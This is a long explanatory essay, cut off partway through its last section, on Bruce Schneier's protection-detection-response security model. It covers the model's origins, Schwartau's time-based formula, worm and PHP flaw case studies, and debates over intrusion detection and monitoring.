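# Protection, detection and response: Bruce Schneier's case that prevention alone fails

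## Where the principle came from and what it claims

Protection, detection and response are the three functions in a widely used model of security. Protection, also called prevention, is meant to stop an attack before it succeeds, through measures such as locks, firewalls and encryption. Detection means noticing that an attack is under way or has succeeded. Response is what people or systems do next to stop the attacker, limit the harm and recover. The American cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier made the model popular in two books, *Secrets and Lies* (2000), on computer networks, and *Beyond Fear* (2003), on security in general. His central claim is that preventive defences fail sooner or later, so defenders also need ways to detect attacks and respond to them.

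*Protecting Privacy and Liberty*, an essay Schneier published in *Nature* some six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, compares three ways to secure a room. The owner can turn it into an impregnable vault; put locks on the door, bars on the windows and alarms on everything; or leave it as it is and post a guard who checks and records the identity of everyone who enters. Schneier ranked the vault best in theory but dismissed it in practice, because no vault is impregnable, coming close is expensive, and a vault is not much use as a room. He called the locks, bars and alarms "the realistic best" because they combine prevention, detection and response. He ranked the guard last because a guard costs far more than the locks and alarms, intrudes most on people's privacy and is the easiest to defeat.

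The locks and bars protect the room, and the alarms detect a break-in. The response comes from whoever answers the alarm. Schneier left this person out of his description, although the arrangement depends on one. The guard's low rank also shows that Schneier was not proposing to do without protection. He objected that the designers had built the room first and thought about security afterwards.

People sometimes confuse this model, which roughly concerns what each defence does, with defence in depth, which means using several defences so that one failure does not expose everything. A second lock on a door is defence in depth, but a burglar who gets through both locks on a Saturday night can go unnoticed until Monday, because both defences are preventive and nothing detects him. In *The Process of Security* (2000), a magazine column, Schneier listed defence in depth as one of eight pieces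 of advice on prevention and put detection and response under a separate heading. The distinction is a little blurred even there, because his example of defence in depth combines a firewall and strong authentication with an intrusion detection system, which watches a network for signs of attack. Adding more defences of the same kind also has limits. Schneier warned in *Secrets and Lies* that security budgets run out and that "sometimes the pile is not very secure."

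### The change of mind in 1999

Schneier came to the idea through disappointment with his earlier work. In *Applied Cryptography*, the 1993 handbook that made him well known, he had described what he later called "a mathematical utopia", and in its second edition he wrote that laws were not enough and that people needed mathematics to protect them. He took this back in the preface to *Secrets and Lies*. Readers had come to think of cryptography as "magic security dust" they could sprinkle over software, and a colleague told him that the world was full of bad security systems designed by people who had read his book. The mathematics had held up, but as a consultant he kept finding weak points in the hardware, the software, the networks and the people.

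Schneier began *Secrets and Lies* in 1997 and was due to deliver it by April 1998. Two-thirds of the way through, he recalled in *A Personal Message from the Author*, he realised that he had given the reader no hope and had none to give. He put the manuscript away for more than a year. The book's *Afterword* describes his consulting business booming in early 1999 while attackers broke his firm's designs in the real world, often through bad implementations of good cryptography. In April 1999 he had what he calls his epiphany, that security was about managing risk and that detection and response were "just as important as prevention". He delivered the book in April 2000, two years late.

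Schneier's business changed along with his views. Charles Mann reported in *Homeland Insecurity*, a 2002 profile in *The Atlantic*, that Schneier closed his five-person cryptography consultancy in 1999 and reopened it as Counterpane Internet Security, which monitored clients' networks for intruders. By the time he published the argument for detection and response, he was also selling them. His commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the strongest versions of the argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

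The view Schneier gave up came from the way cryptographers frame a problem. They draw boxes for the parties and lines between them, define the attackers and what each can do, and pick a countermeasure for each threat. The defender wins if the countermeasure works and loses if it fails. Jon Udell, who reviewed the book for *Byte* magazine, gave the example of a single encrypted message, where the defender has lost once someone cracks it.

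Risk is a matter of degree, and a business can decide how much of it to accept. Schneier's favourite example in *The Process of Security* was the credit card industry, which by his figures lost $10 billion a year to fraud in the United States without any sign that Visa or MasterCard would go under. The companies could estimate their losses. They knew, for instance, that Internet purchases cost them about ten times as much in fraud as purchases where the customer presented the card, so they were pushing for new payment systems. The newer view of security would judge that the companies were doing fairly well, even though the older view would count every fraud as a defeat.

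The slogan "security is a process, not a product", which has since had its critics, is part of this change. A firm can buy and install a product, but a process is work that people keep doing, such as installing patches, reading logs, investigating anything odd, repairing damage and pursuing intruders. Schneier did not want processes to replace products. He thought that every product has flaws and that catching the people who exploit them takes continuing work. In his example, an attacker uses a flaw in a firewall and also gets past the intrusion detection system. The attacker's attempts to gain full control of an internal server still leave traces in its log, and someone reading the log at the firm catches the intruder in progress.

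### The argument and its weak points

Schneier's case has four premises. He gave three in *Network Security. Its Not About the Technology*, an article for *CIO*, a magazine for heads of corporate computing. He gave the fourth in the September 2000 issue of his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*.

1. A defender must cover every line of attack, and an attacker needs a single weakness.
2. Modern networks are so complex that nobody can secure them fully.
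3. Skilled attackers build their methods into automatic tools, which people with no skill can then run.
4. A purely preventive product either holds or fails.

Therefore a defender needs detection and response as well as protection.

Schneier's argument depends mostly on complexity and the all-or-nothing character of prevention. Attackers need only one weakness, and thousands of unskilled people have attack tools, but these facts make failures more frequent only if the network has weaknesses. Schneier also overstated the attacker's position when he told *CIO*'s readers that attackers have all the advantages. In *The Process of Security*, he acknowledged that defenders have a large advantage because they know the network and attackers do not, so decoys and booby traps can make an intruder's job harder.

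In discussing complexity, Schneier wrote that securing modern networks properly was impossible, not just difficult. His best evidence was the history of buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits there, often letting an attacker run code. Programmers had known about them since the 1960s, yet they accounted for over two-thirds of the 1998 advisories from CERT, a centre that published warnings about security flaws. This record shows that the industry had failed to remove a familiar flaw for some 35 years, but not that removing it was impossible. When the book came out, the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, asked whether Schneier had never heard of capability security, a way of designing systems so that a program can touch only those resources for which it holds an explicit permission. The objection is fair against the word "impossible",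 but it weakens his conclusion less, because the conclusion requires only that defenders cannot be sure their protection will hold.

Detection and response also depend on an assumption the list leaves out. They help only if the attack leaves signs that someone notices, there is time to act, and people can stop or repair the harm. Schneier was optimistic about this in 2000, when he wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that an alarm system able to spot attacks in progress, whatever flaw they used, could completely close the "window of exposure", his term for the danger a flaw creates until users have installed a patch. But a network alarm system is itself complex software, so by his own premise it will have weaknesses too. A year later, he wrote more guardedly in *Nature* that monitoring was "not perfect" and that it took people to separate real attacks from false alarms.

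Schneier also stated the conclusion in a modest and a stronger form. In *Crypto-Gram*, he argued that prevention is not enough and that good security includes detection and response alongside protection. In the stronger version, in the *CIO* article, he told companies to stop looking for preventive technology that would make threats go away and to manage their risks, adding, "And that doesn't mean more prevention; it means detection and response." He ended by saying that heads of computing must invest in monitoring services. Some readers also found the stronger version in the book. *Secrets and Lies: Nine Years Later*, a 2013 review, listed "Detection is much more important than prevention" as one of the book's two main points.

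The premises support only the modest version, not the stronger one. Knowing that protection sometimes fails isn't enough to decide where a firm's next dollar would do most good, because that depends on what the firm already has and what each improvement costs. In the *CIO* article, Schneier used the example of Microsoft, which discovered in October 2000 that an intruder had entered its network weeks earlier. Administrators noticed 20 new accounts appearing on a server, went back through their logs and worked out how he had got in. Schneier argued that Microsoft could have thrown the intruder out at the point of entry if someone had been reading those logs as they came in. That is plausible, though Microsoft had released few details. The case is a good example of evidence that sat unread, but it doesn't compare monitoring with better protection. His other example, that no bank thinks its safe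 is good enough to do without an alarm, supports the modest version, since banks still buy safes.

Some of Schneier's own evidence supports prevention. In *The Process of Security* he wrote that most successful attacks on networks used known flaws for which patches already existed. In *Crypto-Gram* he mentioned a series of credit card thefts in early 2000 that relied on a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, for which a patch had been out for a year and a half. Prompt patching, which is a form of prevention, would have stopped those thefts. Patching is also a process, so the evidence is consistent with his slogan, but it makes his advice against more prevention look much weaker.

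### What *Beyond Fear* adds

Three years later, in *Beyond Fear*, Schneier applied the model beyond computing, to homes, banks, airports and armies. Chapter 11 is titled "Detection works where prevention fails" and chapter 12 is titled "Detection is useless without response". He explained that prevention is attractive because it is passive (a wall works without anyone doing anything), but that it is also the hardest part of security to get right and often the most expensive.

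In chapter 12, Schneier adds that detection depends on response. If nobody will come to the building, an alarm does little beyond scaring off some burglars. He divided response into five kinds. Reaction is aimed at the attacker, while mitigation protects the thing under attack, as when sprinklers limit a fire. Recovery means putting things right afterwards, for instance from a backup. Forensics means working out what happened and who did it, and counterattack means striking back. Some of these conflict, because cleaning up a break-in quickly tends to destroy the evidence, and preserving the evidence delays the clean-up.

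One of Schneier's examples concerns Russia, where car thieves would shoot an owner who came out to answer the alarm. Because owners could not respond safely, they went back to a physical barrier and set bear traps under the accelerator pedal. This limits the whole principle, because detection is only as useful as the response somebody can actually make.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Robert Ayers set out the three-part model before Schneier did, in *Developing the Information Warfare Defense*, a briefing with slides dated 4 December 1995. Ayers ran the information security programme office at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which was in charge of the US military's shared networks. He called for a balance of protection, detection and reaction. He wrote that absolute protection of the military's information systems was "neither technically nor financially achievable" and that some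 attacks would succeed. His definition of detection required it to be quick enough to make a reaction possible.

Ayers also used a slide to contrast yesterday's rule, which was to operate no system with known vulnerabilities, with today's, which was to know the vulnerabilities, operate with them and manage them. Schneier took nearly the same step, from avoiding threats to managing risk, more than three years later, in April 1999. Ayers already had a plan and a schedule for putting the new rule into practice. He wanted to secure the backbone network and the main computing centres, develop tools for recognising attacks, and equip control centres that could reroute traffic, isolate parts of the network or send out a response team. Staff would rehearse in war games.

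Ira Winkler, a security consultant, also gave the model a military origin. In *The Security Triad*, a post for the RSA Conference, he traced protection, detection and reaction to studies of information warfare for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Part of the idea was familiar to civilian specialists too. *Beyond Fear, Bruce Schneier*, a review of the book, observed that it treated prevention and detection separately from the "classic matrix of controls", the standard scheme for sorting safeguards into preventive, detective and other types. The review warmly recommended the book to the public but said professionals were unlikely to find anything new in it.

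In his foreword to the 2015 edition of *Secrets and Lies*, Schneier called the combination of protection, detection and response the most important part of the book, but conceded that it had been obvious in 2000 to anyone who looked at security in the physical world. It was "a bigger deal" among computer specialists, he wrote, because they still equated security with protection, and intrusion detection systems were only starting to catch on. Schneier, who had once promised that good cryptography would not fail in practice, added an explanation of why it kept failing. He also extended the model from military networks to businesses and everyday life, and stressed that detection depends on response.

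Ayers had asked for protection, detection and response in the mid-1990s, but the industry was slow to adopt all three. In *The Future of Incident Response* (2014), Schneier called the 1990s the era of protection, dated the turn to detection products to about 2000, and called the 2010s the decade of response.

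## How protection buys time for detection and response

Banks buy alarms as well as safes because a safe only delays a burglar. Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests products for safety, rates safes by the length of that delay. A TL-15 rating means the safe will resist a burglar with safecracking tools for 15 minutes of working time, as Schneier (2001) explained in *CRYPTO-GRAM, January 15, 2001*. Other ratings cover longer times, or burglars with blowtorches and explosives. The laboratory determines the ratings by having expert safecrackers attack real safes, and manufacturers have to submit each new version for testing.

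A safe rated to resist drilling for fifteen minutes gives enough protection if an alarm goes off at once and guards arrive within ten minutes. The rating hardly matters if nobody comes until Monday, because the burglar can keep drilling all weekend.

### Schwartau's formula

Winn Schwartau, an American security consultant, turned this reasoning into a formula. According to the synopsis of his book *Time Based Security*, the model came out of years of conversations with Bob Ayers, who had already called for detection fast enough to allow a reaction in a 1995 military briefing. Schwartau recalled in Times Higher Education that he and Ayers worked it out on bar napkins in Warsaw while waiting for their Polish hosts, who were five hours late.

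A system is secure, on this model, if

P > D + R

where P is how long the protection holds against an attack, D is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and R is how long the defender then takes to react and stop it. If the protection gives way sooner, the attacker has some time to do damage. When P is zero, this time, which Schwartau called the exposure E, is simply D + R.

Schwartau used a jewellery shop as his example. The plate-glass window breaks at one hammer blow, so P = 0. The alarm detects the break-in within a second, so D = 1 second. The alarm system then takes 20 seconds to call the police, who take 20 seconds to check the call and 20 more to send a car, which needs one to four minutes to get there. Schwartau set R at two minutes, the best case, which makes the exposure 121 seconds. The owner can then ask how much a thief could carry off in that time. A careful owner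 would plan for the slowest drive, which raises the exposure to 301 seconds.

Suppose the owner locks the jewels in a TL-15 safe at night. P is now 900 seconds, and the police arrive with almost 13 minutes to spare, or about ten if the drive is slow. A safe that held for only two minutes would fall one second short even in the best case. The alarm must also go off when the burglar breaks the window. If the only sensor were on the inside of the safe door, nobody would know of the burglary until the 15 minutes had passed, leaving no time for a response.

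In Schwartau's network example, an intrusion detection system recognises any known attack in 10 seconds. It then takes two minutes to notify someone, five for that person to reach a keyboard and two to fix the problem, so the network is exposed for 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Schwartau admitted that he chose five minutes to avoid embarrassing his audiences, and that notification alone could take up to 64 hours in some cases.

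Schneier considered reaction the most critical part and the one people overlooked. For example, when the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked it in February 2014, he told ground control that he had seized the plane, so detection took no time. He landed in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning without a Swiss military escort, because the Swiss Air Force did not start work until eight.

### How often the defender looks

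*When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) turns Schwartau's protection, detection and response times into a game between an attacker and a defender. Each tries to control the same system for as much of the time as possible at the lowest cost. The attacker strikes at regular intervals and needs time P to break in. The defender checks the system at regular intervals and needs time D to find an intruder and time R to restore the system. Every check and repair adds to the defender's costs.

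Farhang and Grossklags made one assumption that is hard on the defender, which is that a check never catches an attack in progress. It works only after the attacker has got in, like the sensor inside the safe. Write A for the time between attacks and C for the time between checks. If the defender checks often enough (C is no more than A − P − D − R), the share of the time for which the defender controls the system is

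1 − (C/2 + D + R) / A

P does not appear in this formula. However long the break-in took, the intruder then keeps the system until the next check, which is half an interval away on average, and for a further D + R after that. Better protection postpones this period but doesn't shorten it. If checks are rare (C is at least A + P + D + R), the share is

(A/2 + P) / C

and now D and R are missing, because the defender looks so seldom that finding and removing an intruder faster makes no difference.

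In a hypothetical system, protection holds for 3 days, detection takes 10 days and response takes 1 day. With an attack every 60 days and a check every 20, the defender controls the system 65% of the time. Halving the detection time raises this to 73%, while doubling the protection time has no effect. If attacks instead come every 20 days and checks every 40, the defender's share is 32.5%. Doubling the protection time then raises it to 40%, while halving the detection time has no effect.

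Farhang and Grossklags concluded that a defender who checks often should work on detection and reaction, while one who rarely checks should invest only in protection. This counts against Schneier's general advice to companies to spend on detection, which suits only those that will keep checking. Protection also has an indirect benefit in the model. The formulas hold the rate of attacks fixed, but an attacker who can choose that rate attacks less often when breaking in takes longer.

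In this greatly simplified model, the three times are constant, both sides keep to a timetable, and a check always finds an intruder who is there. Farhang and Grossklags looked for real values and found few. Of 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in a public database of breaches, only 150 had an exact discovery time, which averaged 198 days. Five had an exact figure for how long the thieves took to get data out, and in at least four of those, they had finished before the victim noticed anything.

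### Putting a number on protection

Schwartau's formula requires a value for P, but nobody can rate a network's resistance in minutes. In January 2001, Schneier argued against a plan by the new Center for Internet Security to rate network products much as Underwriters Laboratories rates safes. Safecracking tools change slowly, he wrote, but a couple of dozen new flaws turned up in major software products every week, so a rating would be out of date within months. A safe is equally hard to crack in a bank or a house, whereas a firewall's strength depends on how its owner has configured it and what else is on the network. He also doubted that time was the right unit, because computer attacks "don't take time in the same way that safecracking does". A server with no known weakness may resist attack for years, then be broken into within seconds once someone publishes a flaw.

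Schwartau agreed that P was unknowable for networks. He proposed setting it to zero unless a vendor would guarantee otherwise in writing, and measuring D and R, which a firm can time in its own drills. This is a sensible way to find out how slow a firm's response is. But if P is zero, P > D + R can never be true, so the formula can no longer distinguish secure systems from insecure ones and only estimates how long an intruder will have. It also doesn't help a firm decide how much to spend on protection, because it treats all protection as worth the same.

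Detection time, D, is also harder to measure than Schwartau acknowledged. His figure of 10 seconds applied to known attacks. A drill can time how quickly staff notice intrusions its designers thought of, but an intruder who does something new may go unnoticed for months.

### The window of exposure

Schwartau's formula concerns a single attack. Schneier's window of exposure covers the whole life of a flaw, which Schneier divided into five phases.

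1. The flaw exists, but nobody has discovered it.
2. Someone has discovered it and not announced it, so a few people may be able to use it and nobody knows to defend against it.
3. Someone announces it, and the risk rises as more people find out.
4. Someone publishes an automatic attack tool, and the number of people who can exploit the flaw shoots up.
5. The vendor issues a patch, and the risk falls as users install it, though some never do.

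Schneier drew the danger as a curve over time, and defenders want to reduce the area under it. Keeping details of flaws secret would lower the curve, and patching faster would shorten it. He expected both to fail in practice, because nobody can enforce secrecy or make administrators install patches, and because dozens or hundreds of windows of exposure are open at once. So he put his hope in an alarm that would catch attacks whatever flaw they used.

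Such an alarm closes the window only if it meets Schwartau's condition, where P is now the time an intruder needs to do serious harm after getting in. Data theft is harder to handle because, as Schneier pointed out a few months later, a thief copies the data and leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and no response can take the copy back.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm is a clear example of damage that spread faster than people could respond. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a buffer overflow in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate one infected machine becomes 65,000 in a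 little over two minutes. Congestion slowed the worm down, but it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The staff in Schwartau's network example took 9 minutes and 10 seconds to finish their work, and by then Slammer would have infected most of the machines it could.

Slammer spread so fast because it fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to wait for its targets to answer, and its infections took 37 minutes to double. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) describes a response that was quick by human standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a port that little else needed. Blocking relieved the network congestion that had caused most of the harm, such as cancelled flights and failed cash machines, but it did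 nothing to limit the spread because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

Prevention would have worked against Slammer, because Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier and a patched machine was immune. In *The Speed of Security* (2003), a column in the same issue of the journal, Schneier replied that the flaw was one of hundreds and that administrators had no way of knowing which patch would suddenly matter, which fairly explains why so many had not installed it. But he concluded that firms needed trained people watching their networks around the clock, preferably from an outside company such as his own, because automatic programs "just don't cut it". Moore and colleagues concluded from the same 10 minutes that no administrator could respond in time, and that defenders needed tools to detect and stop worms automatically. Their conclusion is stronger, because even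 experts who could adapt "in minutes", as Schneier wanted, would have been too late to contain Slammer.

### Attack and discovery times today

Most intrusions are slower than Slammer, because attackers have to learn their way around the victim's network. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, measures how long intruders take to move from the first machine they enter to another. For criminal groups in 2025, the average was 29 minutes, down sharply from 2024, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the intruders began stealing data within four minutes of getting in, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

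Discovery takes far longer. In its 2025 investigations, Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found a median of 14 days between break-in and discovery, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). For espionage the median was 122 days. Only 52% of the victims found the first evidence themselves. Outsiders told another 34%, and the attackers announced themselves to the other 14% (Mandiant, *M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026).

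The figures of half an hour for intruders to spread and two weeks for them to be noticed come from different companies and different sets of cases, so the gap may be less hopeless than it looks. Mandiant's clients are firms that needed investigators, so its figures probably leave out many intrusions that someone stopped in the first few minutes. Both companies also sell detection and response.

Some groups break in and then pass their access to others, such as ransomware gangs. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. However, Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the pattern appeared in only 9% of the investigations. The second group can also wait before using its access, so a firm that treats a minor malware alert as urgent may still respond before that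 group does damage.

Mandiant estimates that, on average, attackers began to exploit a flaw seven days before its patch came out. According to Schneier, most successful attacks in 2000 used flaws that already had patches, but prompt patching can't stop an attack that comes before the patch. It is still worth doing because attackers keep using a flaw long afterwards, but until the patch comes out, a firm has to rely on its other protection and on detection.

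### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A window of exposure recently opened in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites. In 2024 researchers found bugs in PHP code that was more than a decade old, but nobody fixed them because, as far as anyone knew, they could not be exploited (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). In early August 2026 researchers at Calif, a security firm, working with an OpenAI model, found a way to take over web servers. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, said that AI had let one researcher do in a week what would once have taken a top team months (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). A bug that is safe to ignore because it is too hard to exploit can therefore become dangerous even if the code doesn't change.

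The people preparing the fix kept the PHP flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell secret for about ten weeks, according to Pearlman's newsletter post *PHP2Shell* (2026), but the secret did not quite last until the patch. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). On 20 October screenshots of the attack tool spread online, and PHP brought its release forward by a day, as Daubois (2026), a member of its security team, explained in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reported that mass attack attempts began shortly after the patches came out on 21 October, and that many servers were running outdated versions. Meanwhile, InfoQ noted, operators spent the day working out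 whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had arrived.

Detection gave some warning. The security firm OffSeq reported in *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) that its decoy servers, which record what attackers try, received the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the patch. But the flaws also challenged the idea that an alarm can work whatever flaw an attacker uses. Researchers at SentinelOne, another security company, warned that attackers could read passwords from PHP's memory without running their own code, making the theft hard to detect with tools that look for malicious code.

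The feared wave of break-ins did not come. A week or so later, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew of attacks on decoys but of no actual breach, and none of the public attack code seemed to work. By December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of damage doesn't settle this, because the danger may have been small, or quick patching may have averted a large one. Sanabria put the outcome down partly to luck, since the flaws were very hard to exploit. This difficulty was a form of protection that kept P well above Schwartau's zero and gave administrators days to install the patch, although nobody could have counted on it beforehand.

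Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November. One patch was needed because the October fix had been incomplete.

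## How detection and response work, and where they fail

Schwartau's condition, P > D + R, assumes that the defender will notice the attack. From 1992 the US Defense Information Systems Agency, where Ayers worked, attacked the Defense Department's own computers over the Internet to test how well their owners protected them. *Information Security* (1996), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), gives the results of 38,000 attacks. About 65% succeeded. The organisations under attack detected 4% of the successful attacks (988) and reported 27% of those they detected (267).

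Out of every 1,000 attacks, about 650 succeeded, the victims noticed 26 and they reported 7. GAO wrote that only about one in 150 successful attacks drew an active response, but its own figures work out to one in 93. One in 150 is roughly the rate for all attacks, including those that failed. Some victims may have dealt with an intruder without telling anyone.

The department's protection was poor for avoidable reasons. The testers used techniques that anyone could find on the Internet, against flaws the agency had already publicised, and no policy required bases to fix them. Better protection would have helped more than a similar improvement in detection. For every 1,000 attacks, 624 intrusions went unnoticed. Halving the share of attacks that got in would have reduced this to 312, while doubling the detection rate would have reduced it to 598, although raising that rate from 4% to 8% might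 have been much easier.

Detection was poor mostly because few people were doing it. GAO interviewed 24 people who ran and secured systems at four bases, and 16 lacked the time, experience or training to do the job properly. In an Air Force survey, 325 of 709 administrators did not know how to report an incident. The Air Force still detected more attacks than the other services, which officials attributed to its larger and more experienced response team. The 4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how good detection can get. It also comes from less than 1% of the department's systems, at bases that had asked for a test.

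In a real attack in 1994, two intruders broke into Rome Laboratory, an Air Force research centre, more than 150 times, and the Air Force did not know for at least three days. The Air Force wrote in its own report that "we have only the intruders to thank" for the lack of lasting damage. GAO recommended that the Defense Department check whether its response teams could handle the threat. The department completed a review in 1999, but GAO marked the recommendation as not implemented because the review did not ensure that the teams could do so.

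### The base-rate problem

Software can read logs that nobody has time to read. Some detectors look for the signatures of known attacks, and others, called anomaly detectors, flag anything unusual. Both kinds raise false alarms. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) argues that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do.

Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers log a million records a day. Intruders attack twice a day and leave traces in ten records each time, so 20 records in a million belong to an attack. This share, 0.00002, is the base rate. Write I for "this record belongs to an intrusion" and A for "the detector raises an alarm". By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

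P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

where P(A | I) is the detection rate and P(A | not I) is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless records that set off the alarm. Suppose the detector catches every attack record and flags only one harmless record in 100,000. Then

P(I | A) = 0.00002 × 1 / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

Even this detector raises about 10 false alarms a day alongside 20 true ones. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, there are 14 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so 58% of alarms are real. If the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, a perfect detector raises 1,000 false alarms alongside its 20 true ones, and only 2% of alarms are real. These results match Axelsson's, apart from small rounding differences.

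Detecting more attacks does little to make alarms more reliable. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% increases the share of alarms that are real from 58% to 67%, while cutting the false alarm rate tenfold instead increases it to 93%.

How much this matters depends on how many alarms there are. If the software groups the records in tens, the good detector reports two real intrusions and one false alarm a day, which one person could easily investigate. Axelsson believed that this person would still soon learn to ignore the alarms. He relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, and acknowledged that nobody had tested this for intrusion detection. His argument is more convincing for a large network, or for the detector with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, which would report 100 false alarms a day along with the two real intrusions.

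When Axelsson compared published tests, the best signature detectors came close to the standard he had set, but the anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. This weakens Schneier's hope for an alarm that catches attacks whatever flaw they use. Signature detectors work well on attacks already described, but in a large test for the US military their detection rates fell sharply on attacks new to them. Anomaly detectors might catch new attacks, but at the time they raised too many false alarms to be of much use. Axelsson added that nobody had shown they could not improve.

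### Expert monitoring, and who sells it

Schneier's answer to false alarms was expert monitoring around the clock, which Counterpane provided for more than 450 networks. *Attack Trends* (Schneier, 2005) reports that the company recorded 523 billion network events in 2004, and that its analysts investigated 648,000 "tickets". That is one ticket for every 800,000 events, or about four a day for each network. People can handle four a day, so the base-rate problem does not make monitoring hopeless. But the totals don't show how many tickets were real attacks, or how many intrusions never led to a ticket.

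In *The Speed of Security*, Schneier argued that firms had to buy this service from outside, just as people rely on the police and hospitals. He wrote that only the largest companies could afford to do it themselves, and that even they would do it less well than a company that watched networks all over the world. His point about cost is a good one, since keeping even one analyst on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time staff.

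Outsiders, however, lack the inside knowledge that Schneier counted among a defender's advantages. In *The Future of Incident Response* he wrote that what is going on in an organisation often matters more than the technical details of the attack. An outside analyst may not know that strange traffic comes from software the client installed that morning.

Schneier had a financial interest in his argument. In January 2014, he announced in *I've Joined Co3 Systems* that he had become chief technology officer of a company selling software to coordinate incident response. After Counterpane's work on detection, he wrote, "now, it's time for response". Later that year, in *The Future of Incident Response*, he called for tools to support response under one framework, which is roughly what Co3 sold. The essay's history of the industry, from protection to detection to response, closely follows his own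 businesses. In *Bruce Schneier on attack trends*, the blogger kees (2006) enjoyed one of his talks but was slightly skeptical because Schneier worked for a security outsourcing company.

The general principle that prevention alone fails has independent support. GAO, which did not sell monitoring services, concluded in 1996 that absolute protection was "neither practical nor affordable" and that the Defense Department needed better detection and response. Schneier's commercial interest matters more for his claim that firms have no real alternative to outsourcing, because he offered little evidence for it and his company stood to gain if firms believed it.

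### Gartner's objection

In June 2003 the research firm Gartner called intrusion detection systems a market failure, predicted that they would be obsolete by 2005 and told companies to buy good firewalls instead. Bekker's *Gartner* (2003) lists its four complaints: false alarms and missed attacks, the burden of monitoring, a taxing incident-response process, and an inability to keep up with fast networks. As for the monitoring burden, an engineer at a security vendor told IT World Canada that 20,000 alerts a day was not unusual for a traditional system. Spending one minute on each would take more than 40 people working eight-hour shifts.

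Schneier replied that security did require full-time monitoring, and that doing without the products would not remove the threat. He said firms had to find a way to monitor cheaply and well. This answers the objection that monitoring is too much trouble, but not the objection that the same money would do more good elsewhere.

Richard Stiennon, the Gartner analyst behind the prediction, made the second argument. He said in Hulme's *Gartner* (2003) that companies would secure their systems so well they would no longer need a burglar alarm: "Imagine a world where there are no intrusions." Pete Lindstrom, an analyst at another firm, answered that this would require attackers to stop inventing techniques and companies to stop making mistakes.

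Stiennon's smarter firewalls also had a base-rate problem. A firewall must recognise attacks before it can block them, and when it mistakes legitimate traffic for an attack, it stops business instead of wasting an analyst's time. A year later, Sterlicchi reported in *IDS and Gartner* that large banks were wary of automatic blocking for this reason. One vendor planned to block known threats automatically and leave doubtful cases to an analyst, which is a sensible compromise but brings back the need for monitoring.

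Gartner soon softened its advice. By September 2003, according to a passage quoted by the security blog TaoSecurity (2003), it was telling clients to keep detecting intrusions, though not with stand-alone network systems, and suggesting that they could outsource the monitoring. Gartner (2016) went much further, writing that perfect protection was not achievable and predicting that detection and response would take 60% of companies' security budgets by 2020, up from less than 30%. This spending forecast doesn't show that the money would be well spent.

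### Process and results

People who broadly share Schneier's views have criticised his slogan that security is a process. In *Security is about outcomes, not about process*, Shostack said the slogan had helped the profession but was only half right. He asked whether a manager would rather tell the board that the firm had no incidents and isn't sure why, or that thieves raided the customer database nine times despite a security programme that scored in the top quartile. He argued that firms talk about their processes because they have so little data on results.

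One of Schneier's readers objected that a firm that reports no incidents and doesn't know why may have failed to notice them. This strong objection makes detection more important, because a firm must be able to detect intrusions to measure its results. The Defense Department's tests avoided this problem because the testers carried out the attacks themselves and could count the ones that the victims missed.

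Robert Graham, in Errata Security's *Cybersec-cliché* (2013), complained that process had become a cliché. He wrote that it can't make up for bad products or unskilled staff, and that unskilled people use it to hide their shortcomings. The Defense Department, for example, had at least 45 policy documents on information security in 1996, yet its organisations missed 96% of successful test attacks. Neither his criticism nor the Defense Department's record really refutes Schneier, who meant that somebody has to keep doing the work. But they do show that the work can be useless, so a firm needs to test whether it is effective.

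### Can response be automated?

*The Future of Incident Response* borrows its account of response from John Boyd, an American military strategist who studied fighter pilots. Boyd described a fight as a loop of four steps, and a pilot who gets through them faster than the opponent has a great advantage. Schneier applied them to a network under attack:

- **Observe.** The team collects alerts, logs and other data to learn what is happening on the network.
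- **Orient.** The team works out what it means. The firm may have just connected a new partner to its network, or be about to lay people off.
- **Decide.** Someone with the authority to act chooses what to do, often a senior executive, and must be able to justify the choice later to regulators or in court.
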